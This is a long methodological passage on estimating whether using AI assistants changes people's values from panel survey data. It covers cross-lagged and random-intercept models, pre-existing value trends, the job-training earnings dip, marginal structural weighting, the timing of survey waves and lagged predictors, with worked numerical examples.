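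Another defence is to measure background traits and adjust for them. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that this is often reasonable, and that telling everyone to include random intercepts is premature. If age were the only reason lasting use and lasting independence go together, adjusting for age would bring the false 0.13 down to zero. As with any adjustment, it is hard to know whether the survey has measured every trait that matters.

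Usami also mentions a defence of the older model when it includes an extra lag, meaning people's scores from two waves back. Two earlier scores indicate someone's lasting level better than one does. In the example, adding the extra lag to both equations reduces the problem without removing it. The false coefficient for the most recent use falls from 0.13 to about 0.05, but use two waves back gets a false coefficient of the same size.

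Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, confirmed by simulation that the older model, which lacks random intercepts, gives biased estimates when an unmeasured lasting trait affects both variables. They also found that models with random intercepts depend strongly on their exact mathematical assumptions and give biased estimates when the data violate them.

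One such assumption is that a lasting trait adds the same amount to a person's score at every wave. This fails if, for example, a woman's ambition adds one new point to her AI use at each wave and half of her use from the previous wave carries over. If she starts from zero, ambition contributes 1 point at the first wave, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third. Usami calls such a cause an accumulating factor, and economists have a separate model for it, the dynamic panel model. The right model depends on how ambition works, which researchers usually don't know in advance.

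The lasting levels may not be real. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, build on a simulation by Bailey and colleagues in which lasting differences appeared only because the analysis had left out causes that changed over time. Suppose nobody has a lasting level of AI use, and 60% of the variation in use comes from workload, which drifts slowly (a correlation of 0.9 from one wave to the next), while the rest is noise. AI use then correlates 0.54 between neighbouring waves and 0.49 between the first and third. Simple carry-over would predict only 0.29 for the longer gap, so a random-intercept model fitted to use alone accounts for the difference by attributing about 48% of the variation to lasting levels that don't exist. A correlation between lasting levels of use and of values therefore doesn't prove stable selection.

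Random intercepts remove bias from stable traits, but, as *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) points out, unmeasured factors that vary over time can still distort the cross-lagged coefficients. For example, moving to a city might lead a man both to start using AI and to care less about tradition. A random intercept would not correct for the move, so the change in his values could be wrongly attributed to the assistant.

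### A reanalysis that contradicted a random-intercept result

Sorjonen, Melin and colleagues (2025), in *Using triangulation to evaluate findings from random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, show how much a study's conclusions can depend on the choice of model. They reanalysed data on curiosity and creativity, not AI use or values, from 400 employees of three firms in Hong Kong. The employees rated their own curiosity at work and their supervisors rated their creativity, three times, three months apart. In the original study, Ma and Wei used the random-intercept model and concluded that curiosity and creativity reinforce each other.

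Sorjonen and colleagues obtained the same result with the same model. They then worked out what other analyses should find if the conclusion were true, using cups of water as an illustration. If several cups weigh the same after water is poured into them, those that received the most water must have started out lightest. By the same logic, among employees who end up equally creative, the more curious ones should have started out less creative.

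| Analysis | Expected sign if curiosity raises creativity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random-intercept model, predicting later creativity | + | 0.19 |
| Random-intercept model in reverse, predicting earlier creativity | − | 0.23 |
| Change in creativity between waves | + | −0.09 |
| Scores relative to each person's average, predicting later creativity | + | −0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |
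| The same scores in reverse, predicting earlier creativity | − | 0.08 |
| The same scores, predicting change in creativity | + | −0.12 |

Only the original analysis gave the expected result. Sorjonen and colleagues also fitted a model in which curiosity and creativity don't affect each other, but both depend on lasting traits and on shared states that persist for a while, such as a good spell at work. This model fitted the data well.

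A shared state can produce a spurious effect in the random-intercept model, much as a lasting trait can in the older one. If a good spell raises both curiosity and creativity for several months, unusually high curiosity at one wave is a sign that the spell is under way and that creativity will probably be high at the next wave. For AI users, a demanding project could similarly raise both their use and the importance they attach to success.

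The five contrary results are weaker evidence than a count of five to one suggests. Sorjonen and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect measurement alone would push the two reversed analyses towards the positive results they found, and that shared states would push the analysis of change towards a negative result. Scores relative to a personal average are also a problem with only three waves, because they must add up to zero for each person, so a high score at one wave forces lower scores at the others. The reanalysis therefore does not show that curiosity harms creativity, and Sorjonen and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their no-effect model also didn't fit clearly better than the original. But they do establish that the data are compatible with no effect in either direction, so Ma and Wei's conclusion went further than their evidence.

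### Change that AI caused before the first wave

Values pose a particular problem for the random-intercept model because a change in them may last. Suppose that in 2022, future daily users of AI and everyone else both average 50 on a 100-point scale of independence. Over the next two years, AI raises the daily users' average to 55, where it stays, while everyone else remains at 50. A panel study that begins in 2025 finds the same averages in all three of its waves, so the model treats the extra 5 points as part of the daily users' lasting level. The cross-lagged coefficient from use to values is zero, and the correlation between lasting levels of use and independence looks like stable selection.

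If the daily users had instead averaged 55 since childhood, all three waves would have produced exactly the same data. No statistical model can tell these two histories apart using only the panel data, even with more waves in 2028 and 2029. Cao proves a formal version of this point, showing that when departures from the usual level never fade, the variation they create at the first wave is indistinguishable from a lasting trait. The cross-lagged panel model might well estimate a positive effect of use on values, but it would give the same estimate if AI had no effect on them.

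The problem is less severe when people start or stop using AI during the study. Someone who takes up an assistant between the first and second waves has answered at least once before using it, so the model can capture part of any change that follows. But such people are becoming rarer in some groups. Most Americans under 30 have already tried ChatGPT, so most members of a young American panel recruited today would have no answers from before their first use. A random-intercept study of such a panel could miss an effect of AI on values if most of it happened before the study began.

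## Values that were shifting before heavy use began

Random intercepts account for each person's stable level of a value, but not for a steady rise or fall in it. If the value was already changing when someone began to use AI heavily, its continued change can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

In the example below, two groups answer a yearly survey that scores the importance of tradition from 0 to 100. AI has no effect on anybody. People in the second group start using an assistant every day soon after wave 2, so they are heavy users at waves 3 and 4.

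| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heavy users | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Heavy users from wave 3 | 50 | 47 | 44 | 41 |
| The heavy users' scores minus their own average (45.5) | +4.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

A before-and-after comparison shows the second group's average falling 6 points, from 48.5 over the first two waves to 42.5 over the last two. Subtracting the first group's change still leaves −6, because that group did not change. Heavy use at wave 3 also "predicts" later decline, because the heavy users lose another 3 points by wave 4 and the others lose none. Heavy use comes before this further decline, but AI did not cause it.

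Subtracting the heavy users' own average, as in the last row, lowers their whole line by 45.5 points without changing its slope. Matching people on their first score would not help either, because everybody started at 50.

Now suppose AI does have an effect, and the second group scores 50, 47, 42 and 37. The before-and-after comparison gives −9. If the earlier fall of 3 points a wave had continued, the last two scores would have been 44 and 41. The actual scores are 2 and 4 points lower, so the effect of AI averages 3 points, a third of the before-and-after figure.

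This calculation assumes that tradition would have kept falling by 3 points a wave without AI. Nobody can observe whether it would have, so every design that uses the period before heavy use relies on a similar assumption.

### Testing whether the change came first

With a single value score from before heavy use, researchers can tell only whether future heavy users already differed, and in the example they didn't. With two early scores they can detect a drift, and with three they can get some idea of whether it was linear.

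With two early scores, a researcher can run a lead test, which checks whether future AI use "predicts" earlier value change:

V₂ − V₁ = a + d × (heavy use at wave 3) + e

In the example, d is −3 because the future heavy users lost 3 points between waves 1 and 2 while the others lost none. Heavy use that began after wave 2 can't have caused this difference. But the result doesn't show whether the change in values led people to use AI heavily or something else, such as a move to a city, caused both.

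The lead test assumes that AI had no influence before the date the researcher treats as the start. If lighter use before then had already changed a person's values, the researcher would mistake that change for selection. Counting from the person's first use avoids this error but requires older data.

Anticipation can also make the assumption false. Suppose a paralegal hears in June that her firm will bring in an AI assistant in January. She worries about her job all autumn and comes to care more about security. AI has changed her values before she has used it, but in a lead test the change would count as evidence that AI was not responsible.

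A lead test that finds no earlier drift is often weak evidence that there was none. Suppose 100 of the 500 people in a panel become heavy users, value scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the scores correlate .7 from one wave to the next. The difference between the two groups' average changes then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If future heavy users were drifting by 1 point a wave, the test would miss it about four times in five, yet that drift would add 2 points to a before-and-after comparison over four waves. Researchers should report how large a drift their test could have missed and whether the result was significant.

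### Plotting values by time since adoption

When people take up AI in different years, researchers can line them up by the survey wave in which each became a heavy user and plot their average values before and after. In the first version of the example, where AI has no effect, the line falls at the same rate before and after heavy use begins. In the second version, it falls faster afterward. Such a plot is easier to judge than a single coefficient because it shows how long the earlier trend lasted and how straight it was.

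However, the two ends of the plot may describe different people. Suppose half of a panel's heavy users adopt AI at wave 2 and the other half at wave 4. The early adopters score 40 on tradition at every wave, and the late adopters score 50.

| Waves since heavy use began | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | | | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Late adopters | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | | |
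| Average on the plot | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

The average falls by 10 points although nobody's values have changed. Plotting each person's change from their own earlier score removes this error. That isn't enough if the early adopters were also changing faster, so plotting a separate line for each year of adoption is safer.

The plot also needs a comparison group, since something may be changing everyone's values at once. People who will take up AI later are often a better choice than people who never will, because they probably have more in common with current heavy users. They can serve as the comparison only until they start using AI heavily. They are also a poor guide if their values begin to shift only shortly before they adopt, because they will then look steady during the years when they are the comparison group.

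### Giving each person their own trend

Researchers can also build the earlier trend into the statistical model by giving each person a slope as well as a level:

Vₜ = the person's level + the person's slope × t + effect × (heavy use at t) + e

This allows for the possibility that one person's interest in tradition was falling by 3 points a wave while another's was rising by 1 point. It assumes that each person's trend would have continued in a straight line.

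With only two early waves, the slope for any one person is very imprecise. The forecast for wave 4 is 3V₂ − 2V₁, which gives 41 in the example (3 × 47 − 2 × 50). This formula amplifies temporary noise in the two scores. If a typical score is 5 points too high or too low, a typical forecast for one person is off by about 18 points. Averaging over 400 people reduces the error to about 0.9 points if their errors are unrelated. With four early waves, the typical error for one person falls to about 8 points.

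The equation above can underestimate AI's effect when that effect builds up gradually. If a researcher fits it to all four waves of the series 50, 47, 42, 37, the best-fitting slope is −4 and the estimated effect of heavy use is only −1, although the true effects were −2 and −4 in the last two waves. Part of AI's effect is included in the slope because the slope is partly based on waves that came after heavy use began. Estimating a separate effect for each of those waves avoids this, since the slope then depends only on the earlier ones.

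### The trainees whose earnings had already fallen

Economists ran into these difficulties in the early 1970s, when they studied whether job training raised people's earnings. Ashenfelter (2014), in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, recalls evaluating a US training programme set up under the Manpower Development and Training Act. His office linked the programme's records to Social Security earnings data. Trainees earned less than a random sample of workers both before and after the programme, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. The office instead measured the change in trainees' earnings and subtracted the change in other workers' earnings over the same period. Economists now call this method difference-in-differences, and the −6 in the tradition example is one such estimate.

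Trainees' earnings tended to drop sharply just before they enrolled, so the estimated benefit of training depended heavily on which months counted as "before". Ashenfelter concluded that random assignment was the only credible solution.

Economists call the drop Ashenfelter's dip, and they have since found it in many other programmes. It was unclear what would have happened next without training until a large experiment, the National JTPA Study, randomly kept some applicants out of a later programme. Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, reports that he and James Heckman followed this control group and found that average earnings recovered to their level before the dip within six months, among adults and young people of both sexes. Earnings then rose above that level in every group except adult men. Simple before-and-after comparisons would therefore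 have overstated the benefit of training, because earnings would have recovered anyway. Difference-in-differences estimates also tended to be too favourable, mainly because most of the comparison groups did not show the same later growth.

Extending the earlier trend would have increased the error. If people who normally earn $1,000 a month drop to $800 and then $600, enrol on a useless course and return to $1,000, a comparison with their last month before the course suggests a gain of $400. Extending the decline would predict earnings of $400, making the apparent gain $600.

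| What the researcher compares later earnings with | Apparent benefit of the useless course |
|---|---|
| Normal earnings before the dip ($1,000) | $0 |
| Earnings in the last month before enrolment ($600) | $400 |
| The falling trend continued for one more month ($400) | $600 |

Values could follow a similar course. Suppose a woman loses her job in January. For a few months she cares much more about security than usual and uses a chatbot every day to write job applications. By summer she has a new job, still uses the chatbot, and cares about security as much as she did the year before. Comparing spring with summer would suggest that AI had made her care less about security. Assuming that her concern would otherwise have kept rising as it did from winter to spring would make this false effect larger.

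A better approach is to measure what leads people to enrol in the programme. Heckman and Smith's *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (1999) found that recent movements between employment, unemployment and being out of the labour force explained enrolment better than earnings did. According to Smith, people who had just become unemployed were especially likely to enrol. When Heckman and Smith used this information to compare trainees with people who had been about equally likely to enrol, the bias in their estimates shrank considerably. For research on AI, this suggests recording when people changed jobs, moved house or separated from a partner, as well as their earlier value scores.

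A survey's questions can also hide a dip. Smith had two samples of people eligible for training, and adults' earnings fell in the months before they became eligible in the first sample but not in the second. The first survey collected earnings for every month, while the second collected little more than a typical wage for each job. When Smith averaged the monthly figures over each spell of work, the dip disappeared from the first sample too. Values may likewise only appear steady before heavy AI use because the survey questions were too infrequent or too vague to pick up a change.

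### How often adults' values change for good

Shifting-value selection can explain a usage gradient only if enough people's values shift. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from studies of attitudes and behaviour unrelated to AI. These studies suggest that lasting change is uncommon in adults over a few years.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of why people change their survey answers. In the active updating model, each change becomes the starting point for the next answer, so it lasts. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed tendency and only stray from it temporarily. Three waves can distinguish the two, using this equation for the third answer:

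expected V₃ = α + φβV₂ + (1 − φ)βV₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and φ (phi) is the second answer's share of that predictive power. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third much better than the first does, and φ will be close to 1. If people keep returning to a fixed tendency, both answers predict the third equally well, and φ will be about 0.5.

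Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times, about two years apart, in panels between 2006 and 2014. Answers to about 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and answers to most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, and it was more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes.

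In a follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the three panels separately, which gave them 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of these, the active updating model fitted better in 16%, and 13% were inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. Religious behaviour, such as attending church, was the least settled category, with active updating fitting better in half of its combinations.

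These findings make large, widespread shifts in values less likely, whether before heavy AI use or because of it. They also suggest that a change observed just before someone takes up AI will probably reverse. This fits Ashenfelter's dip better than the steady decline in the tradition example, so researchers should be cautious about assuming that earlier trends in values would have continued.

But the evidence doesn't rule out that people whose values were already shifting are more likely to become heavy users, and a small minority of such people could be enough to create a false effect. Suppose 10% of people's tradition scores are falling by 3 points per wave and everyone else's are steady. If 60% of this minority become heavy users, compared with 20% of everyone else, a quarter of heavy users will be changing, against about 5% of other people. Heavy users' scores will then fall by about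 0.6 points more per wave on average, even though AI has no effect. Vaisey and Kiley say that their method cannot measure what proportion of people are changing. People also tend to take up new tools at turning points in their lives, so people whose values are changing may be overrepresented among AI adopters.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that findings of stability come from short panels and conflict with growing evidence from longer ones that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Bardi and colleagues had likewise found that people's values changed more when their lives had changed more. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* offers a way to reconcile the two sides by asking how much of the difference between people comes from change, which is more useful than asking whether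 people change, as earlier studies had. Across 610 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within individuals was common but accounted for only a small share of the systematic variation in people's answers. On this evidence, stable selection seems more likely than shifting-value selection to explain most of a large gradient, although small effects of either kind of change could still be real.

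### Which panels could show shifts before AI

A panel suited to this question would have measured values at least twice before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and would now record how often people use AI and when they started. Most panels of AI users began too late. The Gallup rounds that Bloom and Makridis analysed start in spring 2024 and measured party affiliation rather than values.

General-purpose panels that have followed the same households for many years are the more promising source. Lersch used six of them, including HILDA, which has surveyed Australian households since 2001, and all six had recorded attitudes or values before chatbots were widespread. Each would be useful here only if its recent waves include questions about AI, but a panel without such questions could still add them and link the answers to its old value scores. People may misremember the month they first tried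 a chatbot, but many could probably say whether it was before or after they changed jobs, which would help establish whether the shift in values or the chatbot use came first.

Even a panel like this has to use the same value questions throughout. If it switched questionnaires in 2023, a change in scores around the time people took up AI could come from the new wording.

### How feedback can keep a difference going

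Selection and effect may alternate for years, but the designs above treat the start of heavy use as a single event, with selection before it and any effect after it. Communication researchers describe this alternation with the reinforcing spirals model. *Reinforcing Spirals Model* (Slater, 2014) presents it as a general framework for media use and attitudes that combines selective exposure, in which people choose media that suit them, with the effects of what they choose.

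*The Cyclic Value-Context Reinforcement Model of Problematic Internet Use* explains that people select content according to their social surroundings, their identity and the attitudes they already hold. The content then strengthens that identity and those attitudes and brings them to mind more readily, which influences what people select next. For example, a man who prizes independence might ask an assistant rather than his family about a career change. If its advice makes independence matter more to him, he may bring it his next decision too. He may also return without any change in his values, because experience with AI can raise people's preference for it.

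A spiral between AI use and a value can fade over time. Suppose half of any unusual rise in either one carries over to the next wave, and each rise also adds 0.2 times its size to the other. If a new job raises both by 1 unit, the rises one, two and three waves later are 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, compared with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13 without feedback. Feedback makes the change last longer, but it still fades. If the carry-over were 0.8 instead of 0.5, both rises would stay at 1 indefinitely, and they would grow only if it were higher than 0.8.

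Slater's subtitle refers to both the development and the maintenance of attitudes, and maintenance is harder to detect. A heavy user whose values have not changed for three years may look like a case of stable selection even if regular AI use is helping to hold those values in place. Person-specific trends can also mislead when AI use and values influence each other. If light use has already begun to shift someone's values, a researcher who extends the earlier trend and subtracts it will subtract part of AI's effect.

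Tsfati, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2025), in *An asymmetrical reinforcing spiral*, provide a model for studying whether values were shifting before heavy use began, although they studied trust in mainstream media, not values. They used a four-wave panel to test selective exposure, social influence and reinforcing spirals as explanations for the link between using mainstream media and trusting them. They fitted both random-intercept models and latent curve models, which give each person a starting level and a slope. Comparing the two shows whether an apparent spiral remains after accounting for each person's own trend.

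### Why adjusting for past values can remove part of the effect

If values affect later AI use, people who were already losing interest in tradition can be over-represented among heavy users, so a researcher has to adjust for past values. But if AI use also affects values, past values are partly a result of past AI use, and adjusting for them in the usual way, by adding them to a regression, can bias the estimated effect of AI use.

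Suppose each year of heavy AI use lowers the importance a person places on tradition by 4 points, and the change lasts. After two years, heavy use has lowered the person's score by 8 points. A researcher who controls for scores at the end of the first year will compare heavy and light users who had the same score at that point. This comparison leaves out the first year's 4-point drop, so the estimated effect is 4 points instead of 8.

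Even the remaining 4 may be wrong. Suppose a heavy user and a light user both scored 46 at the end of the first year. The heavy user would have scored 50 without AI, so something else, perhaps a religious family, probably makes tradition important to her. If her family's influence raises her score again in the second year, AI's effect will look smaller than it was. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) point out in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that this kind of adjustment can produce a false association even when the treatment has no effect on the final outcome.

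Their solution, the marginal structural model, uses past values to decide how much weight each person gets and leaves them out of the final regression. The weight for each person is

weight = ∏ₜ P(Uₜ | past use) / P(Uₜ | past use, past values and other measured traits)

The symbol ∏ₜ means the researcher calculates the fraction at every wave and multiplies the results. P(Uₜ) is the probability of the person's actual level of AI use at wave t. The top of the fraction is this probability given past use alone. The bottom is the probability given past use, values and other measured traits up to that point. People whose AI use was more surprising, given their values, receive more weight.

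In a hypothetical single wave of 1,000 people, half have shifting values and a 60% chance of heavy use. The other half have steady values and a 20% chance, so the overall chance is 40%.

| | People | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting values, heavy use | 300 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 | 200 |
| Shifting values, no heavy use | 200 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 300 |
| Steady values, heavy use | 100 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 | 200 |
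| Steady values, no heavy use | 400 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 300 |

Before weighting, three quarters of heavy users have shifting values, compared with a third of other people. If people with shifting values lose 3 points a wave and AI has no effect, heavy users lose 2.25 points on average and the others lose 1, so AI appears to cause an extra loss of 1.25 points. After weighting, half of each group has shifting values, so both groups lose 1.5 points and the false effect disappears. A real effect of AI would remain, including any part that came from AI changing people's values along the way, because the final comparison does not hold those later values constant.

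A simpler weight would put 1 on top of the fraction, giving the steady heavy users a weight of 5 instead of 2. If the same chances applied at each of four waves, someone who was a steady heavy user throughout would have a weight of 625 under the simpler formula and 16 under the one above. A few such people could dominate the results, so Robins and colleagues strongly recommend the version with past use on top. They use the same kind of weight for dropout, giving more weight to people who stayed in a study despite having been likely to leave.

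### What the weights depend on

The method assumes that the researcher has measured everything that affects both AI use and later values. Robins and colleagues stress that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data. Unlike a random intercept, the weights do not adjust for a lasting trait that the survey did not measure. A study also needs at least two earlier value scores for each person to detect shifting values, because someone who scores 47 may always have scored 47 or may be moving from 50 to 41.

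The weights also fail if some people have no chance of using AI heavily, or no chance of avoiding it. Robins and colleagues give the example of factory workers exposed to a chemical. Anyone off work has no exposure, so no weighting can show what exposure would have done to them. AI use at work raises the same problem if some employers block chatbots and others require them. A study could leave out those employees, but its results would then apply only to people who had a choice.

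Researchers also can't use marginal structural models to estimate whether an effect depends on something that changes during the study. The models can show whether AI affects people who valued tradition at the first wave differently from people who didn't, but not whether it affects people more when their values are already changing, which a theory of feedback might well predict. Robins and colleagues recommend structural nested models for that kind of question.

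In medical research, the choice of method can reverse a treatment's apparent effect. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, studied whether the drug helped HIV-positive men to survive. A low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, made men more likely both to die and to start treatment, and the treatment in turn affected the count. Sterne, in *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, reports three analyses of the drug. Mortality among treated people was 3.6 times that of untreated people in the raw comparison, and 2.3 times after standard adjustment for CD4 count at the start and other characteristics. With a marginal structural model it was 0.7 times (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), suggesting that the drug reduced mortality.

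Sterne credits HIV studies with excellent records of the factors that predicted who would start treatment. Doctors prescribed the drug for clinical reasons, and the most important one was in the patient's file. People take up AI assistants for more varied reasons, such as a demanding job, a recent divorce or an enthusiastic friend, and few surveys record them. A marginal structural model of AI use and values would be much less convincing than the zidovudine study unless it had similarly good data on why people started using AI.

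## How survey timing and measurement error affect the answer

A panel study can measure everything that leads people to take up AI and still get the direction of cause and effect wrong. Its waves may be too far apart to detect an effect, or it may measure AI use so poorly that values appear to drive AI use.

### When the gap between waves is wrong

In the following example, u and v are again a person's departures from their usual AI use and their usual score on a value such as independence, this time month by month. Half of any departure carries over to the next month. Use affects the value a month later, but the value has no effect on use:

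uₜ = 0.5uₜ₋₁ + e₁

vₜ = 0.5vₜ₋₁ + 0.2uₜ₋₁ + e₂

If a woman's use is 1 unit above normal in January, her value score is 0.2 higher in February. It is still 0.2 higher in March. Half of February's rise remains, and her February use, still 0.5 above normal, adds another 0.1. After that, the effect fades. With n months between waves, the coefficient for use predicting values is 0.2 × n × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹.

| Months between waves | 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
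|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for use predicting values | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| People needed to detect it four times in five | 140 | 790 | 5,700 | 5.8 million |

The bottom row assumes that both scores have a standard deviation of 1. A panel study of chatbot use and loneliness left four months between waves. At that interval, half of the one-month coefficient would remain. A yearly panel would have almost no chance of detecting the effect.

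Use and the value correlate at 0.13 within every wave of the yearly data, entirely because use affects the value. But a cross-lagged model leaves this correlation unexplained, so a researcher who looks only at the cross-lagged coefficients will miss it.

Waves can also be too close together, as when an effect takes a year to appear and the survey returns after three months. The best gap depends on how long changes last. If the value in the example kept 95% of any departure each month instead of half, the coefficient would rise to 0.32 at six months and still be 0.24 at twelve. Changes in values may well last longer than changes in mood, which is a reason to study values with longer gaps. Because we don't know how quickly AI might have an effect, the safest design would survey some people monthly and others yearly.

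### Why the larger coefficient may not show the main cause

When both cross-lagged coefficients differ from zero, the larger one does not necessarily show the main cause. One reason is that the measures can differ in stability, as in the earlier example of false effects, where values seemed to drive use simply because use was less stable. Another reason is the timing of the surveys.

Suppose use affects values as in the monthly example, and values affect use only when people change jobs. Someone who scores 1 unit higher on independence this year picks a job that raises her AI use by 0.05 a year later. In a monthly panel, the coefficient would be 0.2 for use predicting values and about zero for values predicting use. In a yearly panel, the coefficients would be 0.001 and 0.05, and a researcher would conclude that values drive use.

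The size of a coefficient also depends on how much each variable varies in the sample, because researchers usually express both effects in standard deviations. They do this because days of use and points on a value scale have different units. In the next example, each extra day of AI use per week raises everyone's independence by 0.3 points at the next wave, and each extra point of independence raises everyone's weekly use by 0.1 days.

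| | Standard deviation of use | Standard deviation of independence | Use predicting values | Values predicting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 2 days | 2 points | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Office workers | 1 day | 3 points | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Use looks like the main cause among freelancers, and values among office workers, even though an extra day of use has the same effect in both groups, as does a one-point increase in independence.

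A small coefficient can also add up to a large effect. If use stays 1 unit higher permanently, the outcome eventually rises by the coefficient divided by (1 − carry-over). A monthly coefficient of 0.05 with 95% carry-over gives a total of 1. In the other direction, a coefficient of 0.2 with 50% carry-over gives only 0.4. Over years of heavy use, the smaller coefficient would matter more.

### Why past AI use is no safer than current use

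Because this year's values can't have affected last year's AI use, relating values to last year's use looks like a simple way to rule out reverse causation. Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017), in *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, found 77 articles published in eight political science journals in 2014 that used earlier measurements of a supposed cause in place of, or alongside, current ones. In 54 of them, the researchers either did this to deal with problems such as reverse causation or gave no reason.

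Bellemare and colleagues show that replacing current AI use with past use in the analysis usually only moves the confounding to an earlier period. For example, a demanding job might lead a man to use AI more and to care more about success. If he had the job last year and still has it, it raised his AI use then and raises his score for valuing success now, so his past use predicts his current values even if neither affects the other.

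Relying on past AI use solves this problem only if the unmeasured cause doesn't last from one period to the next, an assumption that Bellemare and colleagues call "no dynamics among unobservables". Researchers can't test this assumption without measuring the cause. It is also unlikely to hold for AI users, whose jobs, friends and home towns mostly stay the same from year to year.

Their formula implies that, when AI has no effect, the false coefficient for last year's use equals the false coefficient for current use multiplied by the share of the unmeasured cause that carries over. Suppose the unmeasured cause is the job's demands, and 90% of them carry over. If the false coefficient for current use is 0.20, the one for last year's use is 0.18, so replacing current use with last year's use removes only a tenth of the error.

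When the supposed cause does have an effect, using its past values instead of its current ones can increase bias. Bellemare and colleagues found this in simulations of 100 units observed 50 times each when the unmeasured cause was persistent. When there was no true effect, using current values almost always produced a false one, and so did using past values unless the unmeasured cause faded quickly. Adding the outcome's own past values to the equation, as a cross-lagged model does, didn't remove the bias.

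Past AI use is a valid choice of predictor in some cases where no unmeasured factors are involved. In one case, people's values affect their use only within the same wave, and use affects values only a wave later. Researchers can check this by putting current and past use in the same equation, where current use should have a coefficient of zero. Another case requires that past values have no effect on current values, which is implausible because people's scores are fairly stable from one survey to the next.

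### Models that allow effects within a wave

If AI affects values within weeks and survey waves are a year apart, the effect will appear within a single wave. A model that omits this same-wave effect can reverse the sign of the result. Allison (2022), in *Getting the Lags Right*, describes how Stephen Vaisey and Andrew Miles discovered this in models that compare each person only with themselves over three waves.

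Suppose a woman uses AI on 2, 6 and 2 days a week at three survey waves. Each day of use raises her independence score by 1 point in the same wave, from a baseline of 50, so her scores are 52, 56 and 52. Her use rises by 4 days between the first two waves, and her score falls by 4 points between the last two. A researcher who relates changes in the score to earlier changes in use would wrongly conclude that AI makes her less independent. Across many people whose use varies randomly from wave to wave, the estimate is −0.5 times the true effect.

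Leszczensky and Wolbring (2019), in *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data?*, tested six models on simulated data with known effects. They varied four things:

- how much of the outcome carried over to the next wave
- whether the effect occurred in the same wave, the next wave or half in each
- whether lasting traits affected both variables
- whether the outcome affected the supposed cause a wave later.

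For each of 36 scenarios, the researchers simulated 500 datasets of 500 people over five waves. They fitted every model with current values of the supposed cause, with past values, and with both.

When lasting traits and reverse causation were both present, only two models recovered the true effects regardless of their timing. One was the Arellano-Bond estimator, which economists use for dynamic panel models. The other, ML-SEM, is a cross-lagged model that gives each person a lasting level and allows past outcomes to affect later values of the supposed cause. ML-SEM was more precise, but it was reliable only with both current and past values in the equation. For AI use and values, that equation is:

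Vₜ = b₂Vₜ₋₁ + c₀Uₜ + c₂Uₜ₋₁ + the person's lasting level + e

Here c₀ is the same-wave effect of use and c₂ is its effect one wave later. Leszczensky and Wolbring recommend estimating both.

Their results depend on conditions that a panel of AI users might not meet. When the simulated data had only three waves and included both lasting traits and reverse causation, the estimates were so imprecise that most were consistent with both zero and the true effect of 1. Even mild persistence in the unexplained part of the outcome biased ML-SEM, and a long-running project at work could easily cause such persistence. The simulations also covered only effects whose lag matched the survey's waves, so they don't show what would happen in the monthly example with a survey every six months.

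Allison, who helped develop ML-SEM, objects to including current use. He asks how a researcher would know whether use affects values or values affect use when the two are related within a wave. His alternative includes only past use and lets the unexplained parts of use and values correlate within each wave. He compared the approaches on simulated samples of 10,000 people observed six times. The table restates his results in terms of AI use and values.

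| True process | True effect of past use | Past use only | Past and current use | Past use, with correlated unexplained parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use affects values in the same wave | 0 | −0.35 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use affects values one wave later | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the effect comes in each wave | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use affects values one wave later, and values affect use in the same wave | 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.01 |

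Allison's method is the only one that works in all four cases. In the last case, including current use also produced a false same-wave effect of 0.41. However, his method only tests whether past use affects values. In the first case, use has a large effect on values, but his method correctly estimates that past use has none. A researcher who wanted to know whether AI affects values at all could easily mistake that zero for a lack of any effect. He calls his evidence preliminary because many other possible cases remain untested.

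### What same-wave models must assume

Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) conclude in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?* that it cannot. They describe six models for three waves of data that fit equally well but imply different causes and effects. One has only lagged effects and another has only same-wave effects in both directions, so a good fit for the first is not evidence against the second.

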